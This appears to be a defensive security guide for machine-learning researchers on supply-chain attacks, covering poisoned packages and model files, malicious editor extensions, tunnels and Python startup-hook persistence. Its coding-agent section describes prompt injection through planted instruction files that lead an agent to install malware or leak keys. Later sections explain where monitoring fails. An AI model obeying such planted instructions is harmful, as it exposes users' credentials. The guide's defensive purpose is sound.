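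The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations, which correctly named TanStack's repository and release job because the attacker had taken over that job. npm's built-in attestations reach only Build Level 2 of the SLSA standard, which ties a package to its source. Several reports, including those in VentureBeat and SC Media, said the TanStack attestations met Level 3, but the SLSA project disagrees. Level 3 also requires the build service to keep one job from altering another's cache or reaching the signing credentials, and the service TanStack used prevented neither.

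Although SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, the distinction is real, because a true Level 3 service would have prevented this attack. But the green tick beside a package's name doesn't show a researcher whether the build service met Level 3, and even Level 3 doesn't show that the source code is harmless. SLSA also points to a simpler warning sign in the TanStack jobs that published malicious versions, both of which had ended in failure. An alert for packages published by failed jobs, which only the maintainers could have set up, could have revealed the attack within minutes.

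### Isolated installs

In an isolated install, the researcher installs and runs a package in an environment with little to steal, such as a disposable virtual machine or a container without her credentials. Any malicious code still runs, but it finds no SSH keys, browser cookies or cloud tokens.

A Python virtual environment keeps one project's packages separate from another's, but it doesn't isolate the code, which runs under the researcher's account and can read her whole home directory. The agent-framework malware also searched the settings of up to 300 other running processes for passwords and tokens, including Hugging Face tokens, so even a key that exists only in another terminal window could leak.

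Containers are convenient for GPU work, but people often weaken their isolation. If the researcher gives the container access to her home directory so that it can find her data, the malware can read her keys there. It is better to share one project folder, read-only where possible, and pass in a single token that can read only the model she needs. On a rented cloud machine, she also has to block the container from requesting the machine's own cloud credentials, which both the LiteLLM and agent-framework malware tried to obtain.

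| Control | Look-alike package | Upload with a stolen token | Takeover of the release job | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day cooldown | Blocks it if someone reports it in time | Blocks it if someone reports it in time | Blocks it if someone reports it in time | Delays new features and fixes |
| Lock file with hashes | No help if the researcher adds the wrong name | Keeps out releases newer than the lock | Keeps out releases newer than the lock | Needs regular updates |
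| Required attestation | Helps only if she checks the expected source | Blocks it if the project normally provides attestations | Accepts the malicious release | Many packages have no attestation |
| Isolated install | Limits what the malware can steal | Limits what the malware can steal | Limits what the malware can steal | Takes effort to set up for GPUs and data |

Cooldowns should come first on a research workstation, because they protect every install without the researcher having to do anything. Lock files are worth adding to any project that will last, and isolation is worth using for unfamiliar packages or exceptions to the cooldown. Whoever runs the organisation's package source is better placed to check attestations than each researcher is.

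### Model files that run code

A cooldown in pip doesn't apply to a model that the researcher downloads from Hugging Face, and some model files can run code too. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. Opening a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's code before the researcher has used the model.

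Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default opened checkpoint files in a restricted mode that accepts only tensors (arrays of numbers) and a short list of other harmless types. Many older training scripts turn this restriction off because their checkpoints contain other objects. Earlier versions of PyTorch offered the same mode, but a flaw let malicious files escape it, so an environment locked to one of those versions needs an upgrade.

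The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions to run. Each file begins with a list of every tensor's name, type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the program that reads the file, but would first have to find one.

| Download | Can opening it run code? | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch checkpoint, often `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin` | Yes, outside restricted mode | Use restricted mode, or convert it in a disposable machine |
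| Safetensors file | Not by design | Prefer it where the publisher offers it |
| Model that needs its own Python code | Yes, once the researcher allows it | Read the code and fix the exact commit |
| Dataset with a loading script | Yes, in older versions of the loading library | Use a copy in a plain data format such as Parquet |

PyTorch checkpoints and Python's startup hooks can both end in `.pth`, but they are unrelated. A defender who searches for suspicious `.pth` files will find many harmless models.

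A model repository can contain harmful code even if its weights are safe. Some new models need Python code that Hugging Face's `transformers` library doesn't include yet, and the library will download and run that code if the researcher sets `trust_remote_code` to true. People often copy this setting from a model's instructions without considering what it permits. Dataset loading scripts carry the same risk. Hugging Face removed support for them in version 4.0 of its `datasets` library in 2025, but a researcher who keeps an older version to reproduce a paper can still run them.

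Scanners on model hubs catch some malicious pickle files by looking for dangerous functions. They can miss an unfamiliar function or a damaged file that runs its code before the loader reaches the error, so a clean scan isn't a good reason to turn off restricted mode.

Model repositories can also change after the researcher has checked them. Download tools fetch the latest version by default, so an attacker who steals the publisher's write token can replace a trusted model or its code, much as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM. The researcher can request an exact commit instead, which works much like a lock file. If the model loads code from a second repository, she has to specify a commit for that repository too.

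## Vetting extensions, tunnels and coding agents

Unlike a model pinned to one commit, editor and browser extensions usually update themselves in the background, so a researcher seldom knows which version of their code she is running. Once she approves an extension, later versions get the same access without further approval.

### What each add-on can reach

| Add-on | What it can normally reach | What limits it |
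|---|---|---|
| Editor extension | Every file and program the researcher's account can use | Very little |
| Browser extension | Pages, and often cookies, on the sites its permissions cover | The browser's permission system |
| Editor tunnel | The machine's files and command line, from anywhere on the internet | The sign-in to the linked account |
| Coding agent | The files and commands available to the account it runs under | Approval prompts and, where switched on, a sandbox |

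VS Code doesn't sandbox its extensions, so a colour theme that contains code can read SSH keys as easily as a debugger extension can. When a researcher edits files on a cluster over SSH, many of her extensions run there too, under her cluster account.

A browser extension with permission to read every site can see private code, mail and cloud consoles, and if it can also read cookies, it can steal the user's sessions. It normally can't read key files on the disk.

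### The Cyberhaven browser extension

On 24 December 2024 an attacker phished an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, and used the stolen access to publish a malicious version of its Chrome extension. Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*, reports that the code was active for about 25 hours. It could take cookies and signed-in sessions from browsers that updated during that time, and the attacker mainly targeted accounts on social media advertising and AI platforms.

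The extension had over 400,000 users, and LayerX (2024) presumed that the breach had affected them all. That is probably an overestimate, because a browser that stayed closed over Christmas would not have fetched the update. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) adds that the same campaign may have compromised more than 30 other extensions, which together had over 2.6 million users, though not all of those users necessarily had data stolen.

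A few machines also received a settings file aimed at ChatGPT. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) gives their share as .0002% of affected machines, which would be less than one machine out of 400,000. The company may have meant a fraction of 0.0002, or about 80 machines.

Afterwards, Cyberhaven let only its security team approve outside apps that ask for access to company accounts. It also planned to let customers choose when they receive updates, which could have let them avoid this one.

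### GlassWorm and the editor marketplaces

VS Code gets its extensions from Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace. Many editors built from VS Code's source instead use Open VSX, a registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. Since at least early 2025, a criminal group has published malicious extensions there in a campaign called GlassWorm. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026), the group disguised the extensions as time trackers and code formatters and aimed them at several editors, including Cursor and the data-science editor Positron. The malware ran on Windows, macOS and Linux. The group used the credentials it stole to plant malicious code in more than 300 GitHub repositories.

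Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) traced some of the extensions to publishing tokens that developers had leaked in public repositories. The foundation disputes the name "worm", because the malware didn't spread by itself, and considers the reported 35,800 downloads inflated by bots. Both objections are reasonable, although they come from the registry's operator. The foundation also declared the incident "fully contained and closed" on 21 October 2025, but the campaign continued. In March 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Socket had found at least 72 more malicious extensions since the end of January. In April Socket found another 73, at least six of which had begun delivering malware, according to VPNCentral's *73 Open VSX Sleeper Extensions Linked to GlassWorm Activate New Malware Campaign* (2026).

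Many of the 2026 extensions were harmless when they appeared. An extension can list other extensions that it needs, and the editor installs those automatically. The attackers waited until people trusted an extension, then released an update that added a malicious one to its list. A researcher who read the extension's code when she installed it would have found nothing wrong.

On 26 May CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut all four channels through which the criminals controlled infected machines. This stopped new instructions but could not recover stolen credentials. In October *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) described two malicious themes linked to GlassWorm, with thousands of installs across Open VSX and the Microsoft marketplace. Researchers therefore can't avoid the problem by using only Microsoft's marketplace.

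Other attackers also copy extensions. *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX that all contacted the same domain. Of these, 19 collected details of the user's Git and build-system identity.

### From an Nx Console update to GitHub's repositories

Nx Console is a VS Code extension for Nx, a tool that builds large software projects. In *Postmortem*, Hsu (2026) traces the extension's compromise to the TanStack attack of 11 May 2026. A contributor to Nx installed one of the poisoned packages 77 minutes after its release. The project they were working on had a seven-day cooldown on new releases, but its old version of pnpm ignored the setting. The malware took the contributor's GitHub command-line token and was using it within 74 seconds.

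A week later, at 12:30 UTC on 18 May, the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console in the contributor's name. It passed the automated checks at both marketplaces. At the time, any core contributor could release the extension without a second person's approval.

Microsoft's marketplace emails publishers after every upload. A maintainer who wasn't expecting a release read the email at 12:36 and withdrew the malicious version 11 minutes later. It had been available there for about 18 minutes, according to Mosajjal (2026) in *Nx Console 18.95.0*, which agrees with the upload and removal times. Many accounts give only 11 minutes because they count from when the maintainer read the email. Open VSX sends no such email, and the malicious version stayed there for about 36 minutes.

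It is unclear how many people received it. Microsoft counted 28 installs, Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 addresses, and Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. One machine can activate an extension several times, so 6,000 probably overstates the number of machines. Microsoft's 28 may leave out automatic updates. Hsu advises anyone who had automatic updates on during those minutes to assume that the attacker got in.

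One of the machines belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says the company detected the compromise the same day and that the attacker's claim to have copied about 3,800 internal repositories was broadly consistent with its findings. GitHub blamed a third party's VS Code extension without naming it, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies it as the malicious Nx Console. Sophos (2026) reports that the attacker claimed to be TeamPCP.

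GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' repositories, though some internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. It replaced its most important secrets over the next two days. It also replaced the key that signs updates for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that customers run themselves, so their administrators had to install a new public key before they could update. Delaying extension updates by even one hour would have kept the malicious version off the employee's machine.

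### The fake Claude Code update at Cursor

In October 2026 an attacker reached users of the Cursor editor through records of coding-agent sessions. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker obtained the access key to a storage bucket that Cursor had shared with Fireworks, a company that trains and runs AI models, after Fireworks exposed the key. The bucket held session records, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was allowed to use for training. A few contained credentials that nobody had removed.

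Fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials in those records, but those credentials let the attacker enter some of Cursor's internal tools. There the attacker found another credential, which gave access to the servers that deliver extensions to Cursor users. On 29 October the attacker replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension on those servers with a malicious copy, which stayed available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

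Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the copy added the attacker's SSH key to the user's account and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could sign in. Signing in also required the machine to accept SSH connections, and on most machines the malware lacked the administrator rights to enable SSH. A researcher who had already enabled it to reach her workstation from home might not have been protected. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension would not remove the scripts it had left behind.

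Early reports of the attack contained mistakes. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) said that the malicious version came from Open VSX, but Cursor later found that Open VSX had never carried it. Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313. The company later added 2.1.312, so a defender who checked only on the first day could have missed an infected laptop. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) notes that only the Windows and macOS builds were affected, although OpenSourceMalware found that the code could also run on Linux.

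### What a bad update looks like

The researcher will probably see nothing unusual. In the Claude Code copy, the attacker put 66 lines of code before the normal program and changed nothing else. The added lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if she never opened Claude, and hid most errors so that the real extension kept working. The change to Nx Console was also small, adding a short piece of code in one file that fetched the credential stealer from GitHub.

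A defender can find such changes by unpacking the new version and comparing it with the last trusted one. New code that starts other programs, contacts an unfamiliar server or reads key files needs an explanation, especially if the public source code doesn't contain it. Large extensions compress their code into a few long files, which makes the comparison slow, so it is practical only for the most important ones. Some other signs take less work to check:

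- The marketplace has a version that the project's own release page doesn't mention.
- An update requires another extension, or one from a different publisher.
- A theme contains program code, when it normally needs only a list of colours.
- The editor starts a shell, Python or SSH immediately after an update, before the researcher has done anything.

Editors start other programs all day, so the last sign is useful mainly when it coincides with an update.

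### Editor tunnels

A tunnel lets a researcher edit files on her workstation from another computer without opening a port in the firewall. A program on the workstation makes an outgoing connection to a relay run by Microsoft or another editor company. She links the tunnel to a GitHub or Microsoft account, then signs in to that account on the other computer, and the relay joins the two connections. To a firewall, the tunnel looks like ordinary traffic to a trusted company.

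An intruder who can already run a command on the workstation can set up the same kind of tunnel. MITRE's *Remote Access Tools* (2025) lists this as a technique for controlling a machine, and adds that an intruder can maintain persistence by setting the tunnel to reopen at every start. The intruder can link the tunnel to their own account, so they don't need the researcher's password or security key.

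From July 2025, the Chinese state-linked group TA415 used VS Code tunnels against American think tanks, government bodies and universities, according to Proofpoint. The targets were mostly specialists in trade and US-China relations. According to SecurityBrief, a script on the victim's machine sent the group the code needed to authorise the tunnel through GitHub, and the group could then read files and run any command. Daily Security Review's *Operation Dragon Whistle Uses VS Code Tunnels as C2* (2026) reports that a separate campaign used the same method against Changzhou University in China in May 2026. Neither account gives the number of victims.

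Security products can detect tunnels. Sophos' *Velociraptor incident response tool abused for remote access* describes an August 2025 intrusion in which the tunnel option in VS Code triggered an alert. On a research workstation, though, the same alert may come from a researcher working at home. The alert is much more useful if the organisation has a rule about who may open tunnels.

### How a coding agent gives away credentials

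A coding agent reads files, web pages and error messages, and a language model then chooses the next command. The model receives this material and the researcher's request as text, and it can't reliably distinguish her instructions from the rest. If an attacker has written instructions into a README or a bug report, the agent may follow them with the researcher's permissions. It could install a malicious package or copy a key somewhere the attacker can read it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

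*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* summarises an attempted attack that the company Forever Security described on 22 October 2026. Someone had placed an instruction file in a Downloads folder to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. A researcher who asks an agent to sort or summarise her downloads could expose the agent to such a file without opening it herself.

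Project settings can be dangerous even when the model behaves correctly. Many agents load settings from the project folder, which may name outside tools to start, commands to run at certain moments or actions that need no approval. If the researcher trusts a stranger's project, those commands can run without any decision by the model. Colleagues' projects can also be unsafe, because someone with a stolen token can change the settings in a shared repository. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) lists coding-assistant configurations among the blind spots exposed by two campaigns that used stolen developer credentials.

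There is still much less public evidence of thefts through prompt injection than through extensions. The Forever Security case shows only an attempt, and the Cursor thefts came from stored sessions, not from hostile text. The risk is serious mainly because an agent often has the same access as an editor extension and reads far more material from strangers.

Most coding agents can ask for approval before they run a command, and many ask whether the researcher trusts a project before they load its settings. These prompts help when researchers read them, but one person may see dozens in an afternoon. A dangerous command may also look harmless. For example, approving a command to run a project's tests allows any code in those tests to run.

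Codex and Claude Code also offer sandboxes, in which the operating system restricts the agent's commands. These restrictions apply even when the model has been fooled. However, if a sandbox is set to restrict only writing, commands can still read SSH keys. Network limits that allow access to the code host also leave a route for stolen data. According to StepSecurity, the Nx Console malware could send stolen data through GitHub's own interface and through domain-name lookups, as well as directly to the attacker.

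### A vetting procedure

1. List the extensions in each editor and browser, and remove those the researcher hasn't used for a month. As with packages, she should install new ones from the link on the developer's website. This takes perhaps half an hour and costs her almost nothing, since she can reinstall an extension in a minute.

2. Allow only approved extensions. MITRE recommends an allowlist for editors, and the UAE Cyber Security Council (2024) advised a strict one for browsers after the Cyberhaven attack. VS Code's list can name a publisher, an extension or an exact version. Researchers will want extensions for new tools every week, so someone has to answer requests within a day. Otherwise they will switch to an editor that ignores the list.

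3. Turn off automatic updates and install versions that are at least three days old. If the editor has no setting for this, the researcher can update by hand once a week. She will get new features late, which matters most for coding agents because they change so often. Urgent security fixes need an exception, as they do for packages.

The table compares the allowlist and the delay on the cases above.

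| Case | Allowlist of names | Three-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven | No help to customers who had approved it | Would have blocked it |
| GlassWorm's delayed attacks | Would have kept out unapproved extensions | Helps if someone finds the bad update in time |
| Nx Console | No help if the employer had approved it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code copy | No help if the employer had approved it | Uncertain, because genuine versions had the same numbers |

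4. Use a separate browser profile for the company account, the code host and the cloud consoles. Each profile has its own cookies and extensions, so a bad extension in the everyday profile can't read the work sessions. The work profile should contain only the password manager, if the researcher needs one. She has to switch windows and will sometimes open a link in the wrong profile. Malware running on the laptop can still read both.

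5. Block editor tunnels unless someone has a reason to use one, and offer SSH through the jump host instead. Where tunnels are necessary, MITRE suggests switching off anonymous access and accepting only the organisation's own Microsoft accounts. That would stop an intruder from linking a tunnel to an outside account. MITRE's method uses Windows policies, so on Linux the defender will probably have to block the relay's addresses on the network. Researchers who work from borrowed computers will lose the most, because a tunnel needs only a browser.

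6. Confine coding agents like unfamiliar packages, in a container that can't open the researcher's home directory, or run them under a separate account on the machine. The agent's token should open only one repository. VS Code's container feature normally shares git credentials and a running SSH agent with the container, so the defender has to turn this off. The researcher should also refuse permission to train on her sessions where the service allows it. Cursor says that the theft didn't expose the prompts or code of customers who used its Privacy Mode.

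It is also worth using a password manager that supplies a token only when a command needs it, as Nx now requires for GitHub's command-line tool. A password manager isn't enough by itself, because the malicious Nx Console also searched for open sessions of 1Password, the one Nx uses.

Confinement is the most inconvenient of these controls, because an agent without cluster credentials can't submit a training job or read its logs, which are among the tasks researchers most want to hand over. The organisation can give the agent a separate cluster account with a small GPU allowance and access to one project's data. Before relying on the confinement, the researcher can put a file containing a made-up key in her home directory and ask the agent to read it. If the agent can display that key, malicious instructions in a README could make it display a real one.

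## Finding and removing what an intruder leaves behind

Cursor warned users that uninstalling the fake Claude Code extension would leave the attacker's scripts on their machines. Uninstalling a malicious Python package may likewise leave a program running in the background, or a file that restarts the malware later. The defender has to look for these remnants in the usual operating system locations and in those specific to Python, Jupyter and conda.

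### What Python runs before the researcher's code

When Python starts, it normally loads a standard module called `site`, which prepares the list of folders where Python looks for packages. The module works in three steps:

1. It reads every `.pth` file in the `site-packages` folders, where installers put packages. It treats most lines as folder names to add to the list, but runs any line that begins with `import` as code.
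2. It tries to import a module called `sitecustomize`, which administrators can use to set up Python for everyone on the machine.
3. It tries to import `usercustomize`, which does the same for one user. Virtual environments normally skip this step.

MITRE lists all three under one technique, T1546.018. Legitimate tools use them too. When a researcher installs her own project in editable mode, so that changes to the source take effect immediately, the installer usually writes a `.pth` file that points to the source folder. Tools that measure test coverage can use one to start measuring in every Python process that a test launches. Ubuntu has used `sitecustomize` to report crashes. The defender therefore has to read each hook, and should use a plain text viewer, because starting Python would run a malicious hook. Python's `-S` option skips the `site` module and all three steps.

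Python's developers have tried for years to restrict code in `.pth` files. Barry Warsaw, one of them, proposed removing support for it in 2018. PEP 648, a formal proposal from 2020, would have moved startup code into a separate folder where people could find it more easily, but Python's leadership rejected it. In early 2024 the developers made a smaller change, and Python now ignores `.pth` files that are hidden or whose names begin with a dot. That would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack, because the attackers didn't hide their files. A later proposal would let a package name a function for Python to call at startup, instead of putting code in the `.pth` file. It would rule out the hook in March's LiteLLM release, but October's attacker could have named a function in their own file.

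### The two LiteLLM payloads

| | March, version 1.82.8 | October, version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Startup files | `litellm_init.pth` | `cook.pth` and `sitecustomize.py` |
| Size of the `.pth` file | 34,628 bytes | 12 bytes |
| Credential stealer | Inside the `.pth` file | In a separate file, `cook.py` |
| Remote code | A separate backdoor | A background process started by `sitecustomize.py` |

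The March hook was a single very long line, according to StepSecurity, and contained the bug that exposed the attack. Trend Micro also describes a backdoor meant to give the attacker continuing remote control. It ran as a user service outside Python's folders, so deleting the package didn't remove it.

October's `.pth` file contained only an instruction to import `cook.py`, so a search for long or encoded lines would have missed it, though it would have found March's hook. Both releases also listed their hooks as package files, so a search for files that no package owns would have missed both. It is more reliable to compare the environment with a fresh one built from a lock file made before the attack.

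October's second hook worked only on Linux and macOS. Singh found that it started a background process that reran the stealer every hour and looked for new code to download. If a team replaced a key on the infected machine while this process was running, the attacker could have the new key within an hour. The process got the address of the attacker's server from a file on GitHub. StepSecurity found that file empty (*Top CI/CD Security Incidents*), so the attacker may never have sent any further code. But infected machines kept checking the file, and the attacker could have reached all of them within an hour by adding an address.

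LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling. As *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) explains, using pip to install a clean version would run both hooks first. Responders also have to stop the background process separately, because it keeps running after the files are deleted.

### Other places to inspect

| Place | When it takes effect | Survives deleting the package? | Survives deleting the environment? | Follows a shared home directory? |
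|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks in an environment's `site-packages` | Python starts in that environment | Yes, if the malware added them after installation | No | If the environment is stored there |
| Hooks in the user's own packages, under `~/.local` | Python starts outside most virtual environments | Yes, if the malware added them after installation | Yes | Yes |
| IPython startup files, under `~/.ipython` | An IPython session or Python notebook starts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
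| Kernel definitions, `kernel.json` | A notebook starts that kernel | Usually | Personal copies do | Personal copies do |
| Jupyter settings and server extensions | The notebook server starts | Settings usually do | Settings in `~/.jupyter` do | Settings in `~/.jupyter` do |
| Conda activation scripts | The researcher activates the environment | Yes, if the malware added them after installation | No | If the environment is stored there |
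| Shell profiles, such as `.bashrc` | A new command line opens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User services | The user signs in, or the machine starts | Yes | Yes | The files do, but running processes don't |
| `authorized_keys` | The attacker signs in over SSH | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding-tool settings in a project | Someone opens the project | Yes | Yes | Yes, and git can copy them anywhere |

A kernel definition is a small file containing the command that starts a notebook's kernel. An attacker can change it so that choosing "Python 3" in Jupyter starts the attacker's program first. Jupyter's main settings file can contain Python code, which the server runs when it starts. A shell profile can add a folder to Python's search path, so a malicious `sitecustomize` module in that folder could load even in a newly created environment.

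Clusters often give each user one home directory shared by all nodes. A hook stored there runs on any node where the researcher's jobs start Python, and can read whatever credentials those jobs have. Wiping her laptop doesn't remove the hook. A background process runs only on the node where it started, so administrators have to check every node her account has used.

The worm that spread through TanStack in May also left copies of itself in the settings folders of Claude Code and VS Code. Security Boulevard's *the tanstack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) notes that uninstalling the npm package did not remove these files. The Claude Code settings ran the malware each time the agent used a tool.

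### The Tensorlake worm

On 8 October 2026 an attacker released a malicious version of the official JavaScript package for Tensorlake, a cloud service for running AI applications. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the package had about 12,000 weekly downloads and that the security company Socket found the malicious version about 11 minutes after its release. The malware ran from an install script, which npm 12 blocks by default. It skipped automated build machines and stole GitHub and npm tokens, cloud keys, SSH keys and browser logins from developers' computers.

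If the malware found a GitHub token, it also installed a service called `gh-token-monitor`. Every 60 seconds, for up to 24 hours, the service checked whether GitHub still accepted the token. According to StepSecurity, if GitHub rejected the token, the service deleted the user's home directory. A researcher who revoked the stolen token first, which is normally good advice, could have lost her files and much of the evidence.

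Other reports describe the same trigger but are less certain about the deletion. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) says the service runs instructions supplied by the attacker, which would "likely" destroy data. Marinho's *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (2026) examines a related worm from August with a monitor of the same name. The attacker could change that monitor's instructions remotely, so nobody could know in advance whether it would delete files, reinstall the malware or do nothing. StepSecurity may have seen the instructions in use at the time. None of these reports describes a victim who lost a home directory.

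Responders should still plan for deletion, because this kind of trap has become common. The TanStack malware had one in May, and ReversingLabs found another in a June campaign that published 286 malicious versions of 56 npm packages in about ten hours.

### The response in order

1. Isolate the machine from every network but leave it switched on, because its memory may contain evidence. Marinho explains that isolation doesn't trigger the monitor, which acts only when GitHub replies that the token is invalid. Unplugging the cable and turning off Wi-Fi is safer than adding a firewall rule, since some firewalls return an error page that the monitor might mistake for GitHub's rejection. For a cluster account, the administrators have to suspend its jobs and sessions on every node.

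2. Preserve the evidence. The team should save a list of running programs, a copy of the memory if someone knows how to make one, and a copy of the disk. It can't leave this until after the weekend, because the August monitor deleted its own files after 24 hours. Those files included a start time, which helps establish how long the credentials were exposed. The disk copy contains keys that may still work, so the team should encrypt it and keep it offline.

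3. Rebuild the machine from a trusted installer. The researcher can recreate her Python environments from lock files and copy back her data and notebooks. Restoring the whole home directory would also bring back any malicious shell profiles, startup files and services.

4. Replace the credentials from a clean machine, including everything the infected one could read. Marinho starts with the npm token, because the worm uses it to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, then moves on to GitHub and the cloud. The team should revoke the old credentials as well as issuing new ones, and check for package releases, public repositories and cloud activity that nobody recognises.

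The researcher's repositories need checking before she opens them on the rebuilt machine. The Tensorlake worm used stolen GitHub tokens to add Claude Code and VS Code settings to its victims' projects, with the harmless-looking commit message "chore: update dependencies". Opening such a project can start the malware again. A responder who downloads an infected repository to study it, or asks a coding agent to look through it, runs the same risk. Reading the files in a text viewer on a disposable machine is safer.

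### How long to leave stolen keys working

If a team follows this order strictly, the stolen keys keep working until it finishes the rebuild, perhaps a day later. Attackers can use them much sooner. Martin reports that in the October LiteLLM attack, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to by about 16:10 UTC, about four and a half hours after the upload.

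Suppose a researcher installed that release at noon UTC and noticed the problem at 13:30. If her team isolated the laptop and revoked her cloud key by 14:00, it would have acted about two hours before those tests. If the team waited to revoke the key until a rebuild finished at noon the next day, the key would have worked for another 22 hours. A team that puts off revoking a key can also forget to do it, as LiteLLM did with the master key that Jensen and Wang traced back to May.

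A team can revoke old keys before rebuilding the infected laptop, but it has to wait until after the rebuild to issue new ones. Once the laptop is offline, a colleague can revoke its keys from another computer without GitHub's rejection reaching the monitor. The laptop then has to stay offline until someone wipes it, because reconnecting it could trigger the deletion.

StepSecurity and Marinho both advise removing the monitor before revoking the GitHub token. This order is safer if the team isn't sure it has found every infected machine. A forgotten desktop might still be online with the same token, and revoking the token could cause a monitor on a cluster node to delete the home directory that all the nodes share. The monitor checks only the GitHub token, so the team doesn't need to remove the monitor before revoking the cloud keys.

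The hardest case is when a thief is already using the GitHub token to spread malware and an infected machine is still online somewhere. If the researcher has a recent backup, I would revoke the token at once, because she can restore any files she loses but the group can't undo an infection on a stranger's machine.

### Rebuilding or cleaning

Cleaning means stopping the malicious processes and deleting the known files. It might take an hour, whereas rebuilding a GPU workstation can take a day if nobody has recorded which drivers and library versions it used. A researcher with a deadline will probably prefer to clean.

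Marinho recommends rebuilding any machine on which the malware has definitely run, because the published lists of malicious files may be incomplete. The October LiteLLM backdoor, for example, could download any program the attacker chose, and a program sent to only a few victims might never appear on a list. A researcher who spends an hour cleaning the machine instead might type her new passwords into it while the attacker still controls it.

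Cleaning is reasonable when a malicious package reached the download cache but nobody installed it. Deleting a disposable container is also enough if the malware ran only there and the container had no credentials or access to the researcher's folders.

A cluster account needs a different approach, since administrators won't reinstall the whole cluster over one user's infected package. They can give the researcher an empty home directory, and she can copy in her data and any settings files she has read line by line. They also have to check whether the intruder gained root access. An intruder with root access could have changed files outside the home directory, in which case the affected nodes need rebuilding too.

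## Detecting theft on Linux workstations and notebook hubs

A team can isolate an infected machine only after somebody notices the infection. Outsiders noticed both LiteLLM attacks of 2026, and they caught the March one only because of a bug in the malware. Organisations usually hope to notice infections themselves with endpoint monitoring, which is software that records and analyses activity on each machine. This monitoring is less reliable on a Linux research workstation than on an office PC, and on a notebook hub it can miss most of what a user does.

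### What endpoint monitoring records

Programs open files and network connections through the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (a notebook's kernel is unrelated). Monitoring software collects data from the Linux kernel's audit log or through eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Monitoring software normally records each program that starts, who started it, new files in selected folders and the destination of each connection.

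Logging on these machines rarely records every file that programs read, because a training job can open thousands of files a second. It also doesn't record what happens inside a program. If a Python script reads an SSH key, encrypts it and sends it away, the log may show only that Python started and made one connection. According to Singh, the October LiteLLM stealer encrypted the stolen data and sent it to a domain containing LiteLLM's own name. An analyst would have seen Python connecting to what looked like LiteLLM's website from a machine with LiteLLM installed.

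A Python process that reads hundreds of files and contacts an unfamiliar server would be worth investigating on an accountant's laptop, but on a research workstation it could be a data loader. Researchers compile new programs every day, so an alert for any program the organisation hasn't seen before is almost useless. A researcher backing up a 200 GB checkpoint to cloud storage leaves much the same record as a thief copying it. Stolen keys take up only a few kilobytes, so a limit on upload size won't catch them.

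Some machines send no monitoring data. A researcher may run a Linux kernel that the monitoring product doesn't support, either a custom one or an old one kept because a newer one breaks the GPU driver. Other workstations were never centrally managed because a lab bought them with its own grant. Trend Micro's *Quasar Linux (QLNX)*, an analysis of malware aimed at developers, warns that protection varies widely between developers' machines and that the gaps make a breach much harder to detect afterwards. Defenders can find many of these machines by comparing the laptops and desktops that signed in to the cluster last week with those that sent monitoring data.

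### What a hub's logs leave out

In a notebook, the browser sends code to the server over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages both ways. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (Cao, 2024) examines the security of this arrangement at supercomputing centres. Even Zeek, a widely used network monitor, has trouble interpreting the messages because they are encrypted and the protocols change quickly. Jupyter's own logs don't supply the missing information, because they mostly track usability and performance problems.

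A hub's web log may show that a researcher opened a notebook at 10:00 and closed it at 18:00, but not what code she ran in between. Endpoint monitoring on the hub adds little, because all her cells run inside one Python process. It will record a shell if a cell starts one, but if several people share an operating-system account, the record doesn't show whose notebook started the shell.

Cao proposed a network monitor built for Jupyter and an audit tool inside the notebook kernel that logs each command. Cao wanted the Jupyter project to include both, and based the proposal partly on an SSH server that NERSC had modified to record activity. Cao also warned that monitoring could slow scientific work and that attackers could learn to evade its rules.

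Zeek's developers had begun work on WebSocket traffic when Cao wrote, and newer versions can log these connections. Zeek still has to monitor a point where the traffic is unencrypted, which many hubs have between the proxy and the users' servers. An investigator can also recover some code from the history database that IPython, the usual Python kernel for notebooks, keeps in each user's home directory. But an intruder can delete that database or run code without adding it to the history.

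Malicious code can switch off an audit tool inside the notebook kernel, because the tool runs with the same rights as the code it records. A log of the kernel's messages recorded at the hub's proxy is harder to tamper with. Neither log would contain the code of a startup hook, because that code isn't entered in a cell.

### Rules for Python startup hooks

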